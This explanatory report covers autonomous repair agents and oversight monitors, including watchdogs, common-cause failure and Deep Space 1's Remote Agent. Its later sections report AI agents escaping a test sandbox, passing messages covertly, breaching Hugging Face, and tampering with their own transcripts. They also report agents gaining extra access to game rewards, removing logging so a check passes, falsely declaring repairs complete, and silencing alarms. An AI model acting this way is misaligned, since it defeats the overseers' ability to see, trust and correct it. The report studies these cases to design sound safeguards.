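Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. The reversibility r depends on the kind of action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration. If RC is at least 0.6, the repair goes ahead automatically; otherwise, a person reviews it. A restart with half the blast radius of the worst proposal has an RC of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person reviews it.

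The formula has two weaknesses. Restoring a configuration can never score below 0.90, so it always goes ahead, even if the simulation predicts that it would disrupt every service. And because Bmax comes from the model's own list of proposals, adding a very harmful proposal raises the others' scores. A restart that would do any harm scores 0.10 if it is the only proposal, but would pass alongside a proposal with three times its blast radius. A fixed upper limit on B would help with both problems.

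Operators can adjust the threshold. When Cai and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12 per cent to under 2 per cent, but recovery fell from 94 to 65 per cent, and the share of repairs sent to people rose from 5 to 80 per cent. Testing a repair on the copy doesn't catch a wrong diagnosis, since a harmless repair to the wrong service passes. It would also miss failures that take longer than a minute to develop.

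### Deciding whether to act

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, argue that the harder question is whether to repair at all. Their system can choose to repair the fault, pass the incident to a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing. They model this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a series of choices to maximize its reward while keeping another quantity below a limit. A successful repair earns 1 point, a partial repair or a handover earns 0, and a failure loses points. The limited quantity is the expected rate of false repairs, which fail or make things worse, and the operator sets the limit.

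The system scores every repair for blast radius, irreversibility and uncertainty before it compares rewards. It measures uncertainty by how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome. It rules out a repair if any one score exceeds its threshold. An average could hide the danger. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache may each have a 70 per cent chance of success, but the restart affects far more and is much harder to reverse.

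In one test, a network fault hit a payment service. The standard runbook would have restarted the service, at the risk of corrupting payments in progress. The new system scored the restart at 0.59 for irreversibility, just over the threshold of 0.55, and drained the service's connections instead. The incident ended 52 seconds later.

Dai and colleagues call the limit on false repairs a hard requirement, but their system exceeded it. With a limit of 10 per cent, 11.2 per cent of decisions led to false repairs, and with a limit of 5 per cent, 7.8 per cent did. The system learned from a simulated operator's past decisions, and it can keep to the limit only so far as those decisions resemble what it meets later. It also refers fewer decisions to staff when they are busy, and at 80 per cent of full workload it referred only 2.8 per cent. This reduces the engineers' work, but it gives the agent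 the most freedom when several things are failing at once.

The next table compares each method with an AI model acting without it.

| Method | Harm without it | Harm with it | What counts as harm | Passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu and verifier, live test | 90% | 0% | Repairs that made the service over 10% worse for more than 30 seconds | None reported |
| Trial on a copy | 25.6% | 5.2% | Healthy services that got worse after a repair | 35% |
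| Constrained decision | 21.4% | 11.2% | Repairs that failed or made things worse | 36.5% |

The definitions differ too much to rank the methods. The last two methods also had an advantage over the unprotected model because they could pass hard cases to a person. A comparison within Cai and colleagues' tests is more useful. In those tests, a menu with no trial reduced harm from 25.6 to 14.2 per cent, more than half of the total improvement, and repairs were faster than with the trial. A fixed menu would be a good first step for the retailer, whose nightly jobs need only a few kinds of repair.

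All these results come from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, found that evidence for practices such as undoing an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

### Why the repairer should not judge the repair

An undo rule works only if something detects that the repair has failed, and the agent that made the repair is poorly placed to do so. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents. They independently tested each agent's first complete solution and compared the result with the agent's own check.

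The agents checked their work more than 99 per cent of the time but caught only 61 per cent of wrong solutions. When an agent reported an error, it was right 93 per cent of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 52 per cent of the time. An agent's report that its repair failed is therefore much more reliable than a report that it succeeded. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that agents working on live systems declared the repair complete in 549 of the 595 trials in which they had made only some of the necessary changes.

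A likely reason is that the agent bases both the repair and the check on the same misunderstanding. An agent that wrongly blames a failure on too little memory will add memory, confirm that there is now enough, and stop.

AIR shows that an agent recovers less well from its own mistakes when it has to rely on its own reasoning to choose a remedy. Under AIR, developers write rules that each name a tool, describe an incident it might cause and set out the remedy. If an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, for instance, the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others. Xiao and colleagues compared this with a version in which the agent had to work out the remedy itself. Success fell from 92.3 to 81.0 per cent for an agent doing simulated household tasks, and from 97.7 to 76.6 per cent for one using a web browser. Responses also took about 30 per cent longer. The experiment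 doesn't show who should judge a repair, because in both versions the agent itself decided whether an incident had occurred.

Written remedies need checking too. When a language model wrote the rules, some of the remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

The Washington team's Self-Defining Operator separates the roles. Agents first study the application without changing it. A repair agent then makes a fix, and a "health judge" tests the whole application. If the fix fails, the judge writes down what the repair agent tried and what is still broken, and a new repair agent starts from those notes. A third kind of agent monitors the application afterwards. According to SIGOPS, one reason for this design is to prevent the repair agent from evaluating its own output. The team reports that notes from earlier incidents cut repair time by 38 per cent, but it hasn't published a test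 of the effect of separating the roles.

A second agent isn't enough if it only reads the first one's work. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models that reviewed finished software barely did better than chance. Anthropic had more success with a separate evaluator for website designs, which InfoQ (2026) says opened and used the live pages. It may have done better because it could see how the pages behaved. Bindschaedler's verifier also helped, but it reviewed short plans built from seven possible actions, which is much easier than judging a whole program.

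The judge's feedback also affects how well models correct their mistakes. In the *BOBA* tests, models told only that verification had failed fixed between a third and a half of their mistakes in one round. Naming the failed tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

A separate judge can also signal when an agent should stop. In 1,638 of Fu and colleagues' trials, the agent made every change in the reference solution, yet 672 of them failed. About half of the 672 failed a safety check, often because the agent made a further change that spoiled its own repair.

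Fu and colleagues' judge is a useful example. It runs fixed tests that the agent can't see, doesn't use a language model, and treats missing evidence as a failure. For the retailer's invoicing job, a comparable test would check that every order has exactly one invoice, regardless of the job's status message. The judge must also be protected from the agent. In an early version of *Incident-Arena*, an agent exploited a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the grading machine.

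## Who repairs the watchers

A test that judges an agent's repairs can break, and so can a watcher that restarts stuck jobs. If the retailer's watcher hangs, no alarm goes off, because the watcher is also the program that raises the alarm. The retailer could add a second program to restart the watcher, but that program could hang too. It would need its own watcher, and so would each one after it, so the retailer has to stop adding them at some point.

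A watcher can fail too, so it needs its own watcher, which needs another in turn. Engineers usually end this regress with a hardware timer simple enough to trust, a tree of supervisors with a fixed root, or two watchers that check each other.

### Hardware watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a counter that resets a computer when it runs out. Working software restarts the count at regular intervals, so the computer resets if the software hangs. The timer doesn't have to diagnose the fault, and it has so few parts that little can go wrong with it.

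*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) describes how the Clementine spacecraft flew without a working watchdog timer. In May 1994, after Clementine had mapped the moon, its processor apparently locked up and fired the thrusters. The designers had limited how long the thrusters could fire, but the limit was part of the software that hung. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset worked, but by then almost no fuel was left, and the spacecraft never went on to its asteroid. The processor had a built-in watchdog timer, which the team had left unused over the objections of the lead software designer.

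Watchdog timers fail too. Faulty software can switch some of them off, and a timer that shares the processor's clock stops when the clock does. Software can also keep restarting the timer after it has stopped doing anything useful. Murphy and Barr give the example of a bug that repeatedly writes the same number to every location in memory and so restarts the timer by accident. Or the task that restarts the timer may still be running after all the others have crashed.

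Designers make such accidents less likely by requiring two different values in sequence to restart the timer, or by allowing a restart only within a narrow time window. Ganssle recommends a timer outside the processor, with its own clock and settings that the software can't change. The software should restart the timer only after several unrelated parts of the program have done their work.

A working timer can also hide a fault. Ganssle investigated a product that customers found slow and discovered it was crashing and resetting up to several thousand times a second. Nothing on the device showed that the timer had run out.

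Even a perfect timer only detects software that has stopped. If the retailer's watcher has the wrong time limit and keeps restarting healthy jobs, it will still reset the timer on time.

### Trees and pairs

In a tree of supervisors like Erlang's, only the root has no supervisor, so it should do very little and depend on nothing beneath it. In October 2025, AWS's engineers found that many of their recovery tools depended on the program that had broken.

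*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis et al., 2026) applies the tree to agents whose code a language model writes. The system is meant for places such as homes, laboratories and factories, where agents need to keep running for months. Each agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, and a supervisor restarts any agent that crashes, with its saved data intact. After repeated crashes the supervisor waits longer before each restart, up to an hour, but it never stops restarting the agent, because an abandoned agent would stay down until someone noticed.

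On remote machines, Wactorz itself runs under the operating system's service manager, which has a watchdog. But on the main machine, the supervisor and the agents share one process, and all the agents have the same privileges. A check blocks some dangerous commands before model-written code runs, but Kasnesis and colleagues warn that it is not a sandbox, so a badly written agent could bring down its supervisor. They recommend running such code on a separate machine or in an isolated container.

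Two watchers on different machines can monitor each other, so neither goes unwatched. They exchange heartbeats, and each restarts the other if the heartbeats stop. This works when one of them crashes. But if the network link between them breaks, each detects no heartbeats from the other, and they may restart each other repeatedly even though both are healthy. If both depend on the same database and it goes down, both fail and neither can restart the other.

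### When one cause breaks both

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define a common-cause failure as several failures that share a cause, and warn that it can defeat the purpose of having a spare. The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a watcher is broken at a given moment, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both watchers. Then

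P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that two separate failures coincide. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 900. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 1 in 10,000.

The table extends the sum to a third watcher, assuming that a shared cause breaks all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two watchers both broken | Three watchers all broken |
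|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |

At β = 0.1, a third watcher barely reduces the risk. Adding watchers can never bring the risk below βQ, so after the second, it is better to make the watchers more different from one another than to add more.

When watchers can fail from a common cause, finding one broken should also raise a team's estimate of the chance that the others are broken. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, raises its estimate of common-cause failure when it finds a deficiency that could have affected every redundant component. In the example, if one watcher is broken, the chance that the other is broken too is 1 in 100 if failures are independent and about 11 in 100 if β = 0.1.

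The same calculation applies to a job and the watcher meant to catch its failures. Suppose the retailer's invoicing job is stuck in a loop, but the operations agent decides it is slow because there are more orders than usual and gives it more time. If the agent also repairs the watcher, it will probably raise the watcher's time limit to match, since the alarm looks false. The same wrong belief then leaves the job stuck and stops the watcher from catching it. Agents do make this kind of mistake. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, Claude Code blamed healthy monitoring software for a fault elsewhere.

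A single agent that repairs both might fix each sooner and so lower Q, but the gain would have to be large. Suppose separate repairers keep β at 0.01, and a shared agent raises it to 0.1 but halves Q to 0.005. The chance that both are broken rises from about 1 in 5,050 to 1 in 1,900. The shared agent would have to cut Q by about 80 per cent to break even. These values of β are illustrative, and a retailer would have to estimate its own from past incidents.

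Using two agents doesn't guarantee a low β either. If both run on the same model and read the same logs, they may well reach the same wrong conclusion. A fixed script that restarts the watcher with its original settings is less capable, but the agent's beliefs can't affect it.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave an AI system called Remote Agent authority to diagnose and reconfigure a spacecraft in flight. The spacecraft, Deep Space 1, was on a mission to test new technology. Remote Agent worked from engineers' models of how the spacecraft's parts behave. A planner turned goals from the ground into tasks, and an executive program carried them out. A diagnostic program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with the models' predictions.

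When they disagreed, Livingstone looked for the most likely faults and then for the easiest way to get the task done, such as resending a command, resetting a device or switching to a backup. If nothing worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a waiting state and requested a new plan. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) point out in *Remote Agent Experiment* that purely local repairs could have been dangerous. The motors that pointed the engine shared a circuit board with those that turned the solar panels, so resetting the board to fix the engine would have briefly cut off control of the panels.

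NASA kept a good deal outside the Remote Agent's control:

- **Equipment:** It could command the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control and some power switches. Conventional flight software ran everything else.
- **Communication:** All its messages to the flight software passed through a separate manager program, which could start, stop or abort it.
- **Shutdown:** One command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, would disable it completely.
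- **Time to repair:** It reacted to faults at slightly lower thresholds than the fault protection did, so it had the first attempt. If it took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault.

To shut down the Remote Agent, the manager cut off its communication and then stopped the program. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) says this tight control was important in convincing the mission's managers that they could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

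The experiment began on Monday 17 May. The Remote Agent handled a simulated camera fault by making a new plan, but at about seven the next morning, Pacific time, the ground team realised that the agent had not ordered the engine to stop thrusting. The spacecraft was in no danger, and telemetry showed the Remote Agent as otherwise healthy. Its components sent heartbeats, but a heartbeat shows only that a program is running. The team recognised the failure because a particular command it expected didn't come.

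Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. One had checked for new signals and found none, then missed a signal that arrived just before it went to sleep. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that this deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests.

Havelund and colleagues had already found this mistake in 1997, when they used a model checker on part of the executive. A model checker works through every order in which a program's tasks can run. The mistake was in the executive's own watcher, the program that checked whether conditions on board still matched what the running tasks needed. The researchers recommended a fix, but programmers later made the same mistake in new code, which the analysis did not cover. A watcher and the software it serves can thus share a fault simply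 because the same team wrote both.

The ground team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then stopped the experiment. By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause, and it soon had a patch, but the mission decided not to install the patch because it hadn't been tested enough. Instead, the team designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives, tested it overnight and prepared a procedure in case the fault came back.

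During that run, on Friday, a sensor message to the Remote Agent was lost, and the agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The team had known that lost messages could cause such errors but had decided that regular updates were beyond the scope of the experiment. The error did no harm, and the Remote Agent met all its remaining objectives.

The refusal to install the patch followed months of growing caution. From January 1999 a review board had to approve each change to the Remote Agent's code, and it turned down 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Bernard and colleagues explain that every fix altered a system that had already passed its tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them. The same problem arises each time an agent repairs its own harness, because its owners tested the version before the repair.

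### Agents that maintain other agents

Developers now build agents and other software that use language models to find and correct faults in other agents. Some of these systems act during a task, such as the one described in *Wink* (2026), which watches coding agents and offers guidance when they go off course. Others repair the code. In *SelfHeal* (2026), one agent writes a fix and a second reviews it. If the reviewer rejects three versions, the system returns the third anyway, so the review doesn't block the fix when the two agents disagree most.

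Wactorz also uses a language model to repair agents whose code keeps producing errors. In its demonstration, a user requested an agent that counts the people a camera detects and divides the total by zero once it reaches ten. After three errors in four seconds, the model rewrote the code and the count continued from ten. The new code left out the division the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues conclude that "a repair restores liveness, not intent". They demonstrated one repair and haven't measured how often such repairs succeed.

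A failed agent may recover by luck, so measuring a repair's success takes some care. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) returned failed agents to an earlier point and ran them again. Without repair, 16 per cent succeeded on the second try, and the researchers credited a repair only with improvement over that rate. One of their fixed checks raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46 per cent of runs with corrupted context and 44 per cent of those stuck in loops, but none of the other faults the researchers introduced.

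VIGIL (Cruz, 2025) is a more elaborate maintainer that takes no part in the other agent's work. It reads up to 500 recent entries from that agent's log, usually covering a day. Fixed rules give each entry an emotional label and a strength. A failure with a three-minute delay might count as "frustration" at 0.9. The labels are only a way of scoring events, and VIGIL ignores most events that score below 0.25. The strength halves every 12 hours. VIGIL then sorts the results into successes, opportunities and failures.

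VIGIL may rewrite one marked section of the agent's instructions. It abandons any update that changes even one character of another section, which defines the agent's core identity. It can propose changes to the agent's code but can't install them. Ordinary code enforces the order of the steps, so a language model can't start a repair without a diagnosis.

Cruz first tested VIGIL on a reminder agent built for the test. In all 12 logged events, the agent announced success before the reminder service confirmed it. After VIGIL's changes to the agent's instructions and code, it never announced success early, and the average delay fell from 97 seconds to 8. The test covered only this agent, with one run before the changes and one after.

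During the test, VIGIL's diagnostic tool crashed because one function passed another the same setting twice. VIGIL reported the exact error, suggested two corrections and continued with a rougher diagnosis from saved data. Someone then made the correction by hand, and the tool worked. Cruz later writes that the recovery needed no external intervention, but the paper itself describes this manual repair.

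In the 2026 version of *VIGIL*, Cruz compares the system with three others on a fleet of 20 agents over seven episodes. Only VIGIL detected kinds of failure that nobody had described in advance, in the fourth episode, and none of the four systems raised a false alarm. The results were the same in three repetitions, but this is expected when detection relies on fixed rules, and it shows consistency more than accuracy.

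The evidence about repairs is weaker. Cruz also gave VIGIL records of 100 real runs by a coding agent. All 100 code changes VIGIL proposed were valid and ran without errors, but code can run without fixing anything, as the Wactorz counter did. Claude rated the proposals 4.2 out of 5 for correctness, but ratings by language models can be unreliable, and Cruz found that GPT-4o inflated its ratings by about a point.

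VIGIL also depends entirely on the other agent's log. If a fault stops that agent from recording its failures, VIGIL will find nothing to repair.

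## When an agent repairs the monitors that watch it

If a log like the one VIGIL reads stops working, the agent whose actions it records can often repair it fastest. The retailer's operations agent works all night, would probably notice the failure before anyone else, and knows how to restart a program. But people keep the log, like any other oversight monitor, to check on that agent. An agent with authority to repair the log also gets to decide whether the evidence about its own conduct is sound.

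### The agent's stake in the alarm

Suppose the retailer adds an alarm that goes off when the agent restarts more than 20 jobs in an hour, and one night at the end of the month it goes off. The alarm may be faulty because the limit is too low for a busy night, or it may be working correctly because the agent is restarting healthy jobs by mistake.

Even an honest agent is badly placed to tell whether an alarm about its own job restarts is false. It restarted the jobs because it judged that they needed it, so unless it changes its mind, the alarm will look false to it even if it is correct. An alarm about a failing disk is different, because the agent hasn't already made a judgment about the disk.

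Suppose that 95 of every 100 alarms about the retailer's agent are false and five are true, and that the agent recognises and silences every false one. The command-line agents that Luo and colleagues studied missed 39 per cent of their own wrong solutions. If the retailer's agent missed its mistakes at the same rate, it would also silence about two of the five true alarms. It would handle about 98 of the 100 alarms correctly, yet the team would lose two-fifths of the true warnings. A manager who checked ten of the silenced alarms at random would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding no mistakes.

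An agent may benefit from silencing alarms about its own behavior. If the team counts alarms when deciding how much the agent may do without asking, each alarm the agent silences improves its record.

Mistakes of this kind also tend to stay hidden. Customers complain if the agent botches a repair to the invoicing job, but if it botches a repair to an alarm, the silence looks normal because a working alarm is also quiet when nothing is wrong.

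### How silenced alerts can pass for a repair

A rule that undoes harmful repairs doesn't remove the problem. Stratus keeps a repair if severity is no higher afterwards, where severity is a weighted count of alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. Suppose the weights are 1, 3 and 5, and the system has seven active alerts, one broken agreement and one unhealthy machine, for a severity of 15. If the agent decides that six of the alerts are false and silences them, severity falls to 9 and Stratus keeps the change, even if the alerts were real.

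| Change | Alerts | Broken agreements | Unhealthy machines | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Silence six alerts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Repair the machine, alerts still active | 7 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Severity falls from 15 to 9, so the rule commits the change, although the agent has repaired nothing. Silencing the alerts even scores better than repairing the machine. This example is hypothetical, inferred from the formula rather than from anything Stratus did in tests.

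The rule would then prevent a later repair from restoring the six alerts. Switching them back on would raise severity from 9 to 15, so the undo agent would switch them off again. An engineer would have to bypass the rule and restore them by hand.

Stratus could instead measure severity before and after the change using the original alert settings. The silenced alerts would still count, so severity would stay at 15 and the change would not count as an improvement. But the rule would still commit the change, because it accepts any change that doesn't raise severity. A team that wants to keep its alerts has to remove alert changes from the automatic rule and have someone other than the agent decide on them.

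### Honest mistakes

The agent may silence the six alerts simply because it believes they are false. Claude Code made this kind of mistake about healthy monitoring software in tests by Clark and colleagues. An agent that acted on such a mistaken belief would damage the monitor while trying to do its job well.

People make this kind of mistake too. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the trouble had started weeks earlier, when agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared store of software packages to exchange messages.

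On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity in the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to the test and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted this decision. The alarm was correct, but the responders underestimated what it meant.

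A week later, the agents used the package store so heavily that it became unavailable. The security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. The leaders of the response didn't know how significant the board was, although another team had seen an agent using one in late May. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board. The repair ended the outage but didn't fix its cause. Nobody meant to hide anything, and no AI agent carried out the repair.

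When the responders took the store offline, they did preserve its storage, and any repair to a monitor should include that step. OpenAI's later timeline lists agent activity there going back to 20 April, which would have been much harder to reconstruct from an erased store. For the retailer, this means copying the log's records, its settings and whatever the crashed program held in memory before anyone changes or deletes them, because even a restart can destroy the only evidence of why the log stopped.

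In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) review 683 papers, mainly on agents that update their own memory, tools or instructions. They warn that measures such as the share of attacks a system blocks can't distinguish "a stopped event from a repaired cause". They find little evidence on whether repairs remove the copies and later versions of a harmful influence.

An agent with a memory could repeat the same mistake about an alarm many times. Suppose the retailer's agent silences the restart alarm and writes itself a note that the alarm is usually wrong at the end of the month. An engineer notices and switches the alarm back on, but the note is still there, so the agent may silence the alarm again a month later. To undo the mistake, the engineer would have to find and remove the note as well as change the setting. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that an update is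 shown to be useful if it works once, but that this doesn't give the agent permission to apply it more widely.

### Rewards for a good reading

An agent can also learn to improve a reading instead of the thing it measures, because a training program can reward only what its tests detect. OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the model that drove most of the July incident. In one task, the agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent gained much wider access to its environment than the task required and changed the time. OpenAI says the model received a positive reward in cases like this, which can reinforce the behaviour.

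This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs and was especially frequent when the tools an agent expected were missing or broken. That is worrying for automatic repair because an operations agent spends most of its time dealing with broken systems.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operations agent is in a similar position when it meets a fault it cannot fix. If its training rewarded only a screen without alerts, silencing the alerts may be the only way it can succeed. OpenAI is now expanding the use of graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is unclear whether this will carry over to operations work.

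Selection can have the same effect as training. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which a coding agent modifies its own code, and each new version can produce others. One experiment was meant to reduce tool-use hallucination, in which an agent claims to have used a tool it never used. The check relied on markers that the agent's software logged whenever the agent used a tool. One version removed this logging, despite instructions not to change the markers, and scored highly without solving the problem.

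A comment in the new code described the change as a "structured format instead of text markers", which a reviewer could easily have taken for routine tidying. The experiment doesn't establish that the agent meant to deceive anyone. No such intent was needed, because the scores favoured any version that the check could no longer catch.

Another line of versions made the logging better at detecting hallucinations and led to a version that scored 1.67 and partly reduced the problem without gaming the check. Freedom to edit the logging code therefore produced both an improved monitor and a disabled one. Permission to edit a whole file allows both kinds of change, but testing the monitor on a known failure can show whether it still works. After any change to its restart alarm, the retailer could simulate 21 restarts in an hour and see whether the alarm goes off.

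In these experiments, the researchers hid the checks' code from the agent while it modified itself. The agent gamed the checks more often when it could see the code. Repair therefore conflicts with oversight, because an agent usually has to read a monitor's code to fix a bug in it, and the code shows exactly what the monitor can detect.

### Deliberate interference

Some of the agents in the July incident set out to falsify their own records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave access to two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700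 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had altered what the record showed. All the alterations the researchers found were small, but they couldn't rule out having missed better-hidden ones. They relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and the models overlooked some cases.

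In every case the researchers saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Many had already worked out the answers to their tasks by cheating. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts for cheating, so they had nothing to gain from the tampering. An agent may therefore attack a monitor that has no effect on its score if it believes the monitor does affect it.

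OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but METR found altered output in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't set out to check its claims.

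METR found that some agents went beyond their own records and tried to replace the software they were being tested on with an easier version, but it never saw this succeed. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July and obtained credentials for other internal systems. METR's investigation did not examine this because it covered events only up to 13 July. The same day as the cluster access, a security monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving the package store's credentials. That alarm led OpenAI to stop the tests and, a day later, to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

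These agents were not typical. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release, and the usual safeguards were off. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The retailer's agent, which looks after a few nightly jobs, is much less likely to behave like this. Still, the incident shows that a model can decide to falsify its own record without anyone suggesting it.

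An engineer who finds that an agent has raised an alarm limit can't tell from the new setting whether the agent made a mistake, had learned to chase good readings or was hiding something. Better diagnosis would help with honest mistakes, and better training would help with chasing readings. Removing the agent's power to change the limit works in all three cases, so the team doesn't have to work out the reason first.

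### When the log is dead

A complete ban on touching monitors can prolong gaps in oversight. If the retailer's log hangs at two in the morning and the agent isn't allowed to do anything about it, the team can't see what the agent does until someone wakes up and restarts the log. An agent whose instructions make it responsible for keeping safety measures working would also have good reason to act.

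If the log works 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for 8.76 hours a year. The team has to decide what the agent does during those hours.

| Response | The agent's work | The record | If the agent wants to hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed: stop until the log works | Stops | Complete, since the agent changes nothing | It can't act unseen if another program enforces the stop |
| Fail open: carry on without the log | Continues | Missing for the whole outage | It gains by keeping the log down |
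| Store records locally and send them later | Continues | Late, but complete if the local copy survives | It may be able to edit the local copy |
| Restart an unchanged, signed copy of the log | Can wait for the restart | Missing for seconds if the agent keeps working | It could restart the log repeatedly to create gaps |

Failing closed, or stopping the agent whenever any monitor is down, is the safest choice for oversight, but it stops the agent for longer as monitors are added. With five monitors that each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, the agent would be stopped for almost 44 hours a year. Spare copies reduce the downtime. If there are two copies of the log, either of which is enough, and a tenth of failures affect both, log failures would stop the agent for about 53 minutes a year.

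Only the agent's changes have to stop. The jobs can keep running, and the agent can keep reading logs and suggesting repairs. If the jobs run for six hours a night, about 2.2 hours of the single log's yearly downtime would overlap with them. With one fault a night at a random time, the agent would be unable to make repairs when a fault occurs roughly once every three years.

That estimate assumes that the log and the jobs fail separately. A full disk could stop both, and then the agent would be unavailable when the retailer needed it. It might even be unable to clear the disk that was keeping the log down, because it couldn't make repairs without the log. Someone needs the authority to approve that one repair and a second place to record it. When the log fails, the agent should also finish or reverse its current repair before it stops, and record the commands locally, because halting halfway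 through an upgrade could leave every copy of a service switched off.

OpenAI has adopted a version of failing closed for its most severe alerts. It expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Nobody had shown the alarm of 27 June to be false, so staff would have had to pause the test under this rule if OpenAI had classed the alarm as one of the most severe.

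Half an hour is short compared with the almost 13 hours that the agents in the Hugging Face attack took to get from a single machine to wide control of several clusters, but long compared with the time a command takes to delete a database. The rule also depends on someone answering the alert. If nobody does, the work continues, though OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically in that case.

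A log's average downtime understates the risk of **failing open**, which lets the agent keep working while the log is down. If the agent gives 200 commands a night, or 73,000 a year, a log that is down 0.1 per cent of the time would miss about 73 of them on average. But an agent gives more commands when many things are breaking, which is also when the log is most likely to fail. The average is no guide at all if the agent can bring the log down, because it can then choose which commands go unrecorded.

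A company can also fail open without deciding to. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on the tests in July. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

**Storing records locally** works well when the fault is only in the connection to the central log. The agent's machine saves the agent's commands to a file and sends them on when the connection returns. The file could be altered before then, including by the agent. METR found that agents in the July tests realised they could edit or delete the logs inside their own working environments, and some tried. The agents also correctly concluded that those logs were not the authoritative record. The retailer should have a separate program write the file under an account the agent can't use, preferably on another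 machine. Numbering the entries would reveal if any were missing, but wouldn't detect changes to the entries themselves.

A team can give an agent narrow repair authority by letting it request that a monitor, such as a log program, be restarted from an unchanged, signed copy. A digital signature lets a computer check that a file is exactly the one its owner approved. The team signs the log program together with its settings, and a small program outside the agent's control checks the signature and starts the copy. The agent can't change what the log records and doesn't need to read the monitor's code.

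A restart clears hangs and many crashes. It won't correct a bug in the signed version or an alarm limit that was wrong from the start, so a person has to fix those. Restarts can also do damage. An alarm that needs three failed checks in a row, one minute apart, will never go off if something restarts it every two minutes, because each restart resets the count to zero. In the July tests, a reset of an agent's environment wiped the recent part of its transcript. Some agents tried to trigger resets for that reason, though METR found no evidence that they succeeded. Monitor restarts therefore need a strict limit, and the team should hear about each one through a channel other than the monitor.

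The retailer could combine these methods. When the log hangs, the agent stops making changes while the jobs continue. A separate program saves the unsent records and the state of the hung log, restarts the signed copy and sends a harmless test command to confirm that the log records it. Then the agent resumes. If the log isn't back within a minute, the agent stays read-only and the engineer on duty gets a call. If the log currently hangs for ten minutes once a week and the restart takes 20 seconds, the agent would pause for about 17 minutes a year instead of almost nine hours.

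## When a repair loop meets a stop order

A program that restarts a hung logger will also restart one that an engineer switched off on purpose, unless it can tell the two apart. If a repair loop's desired state is "running", the loop treats a shutdown as a fault and corrects it.

### Why a stopped process comes back

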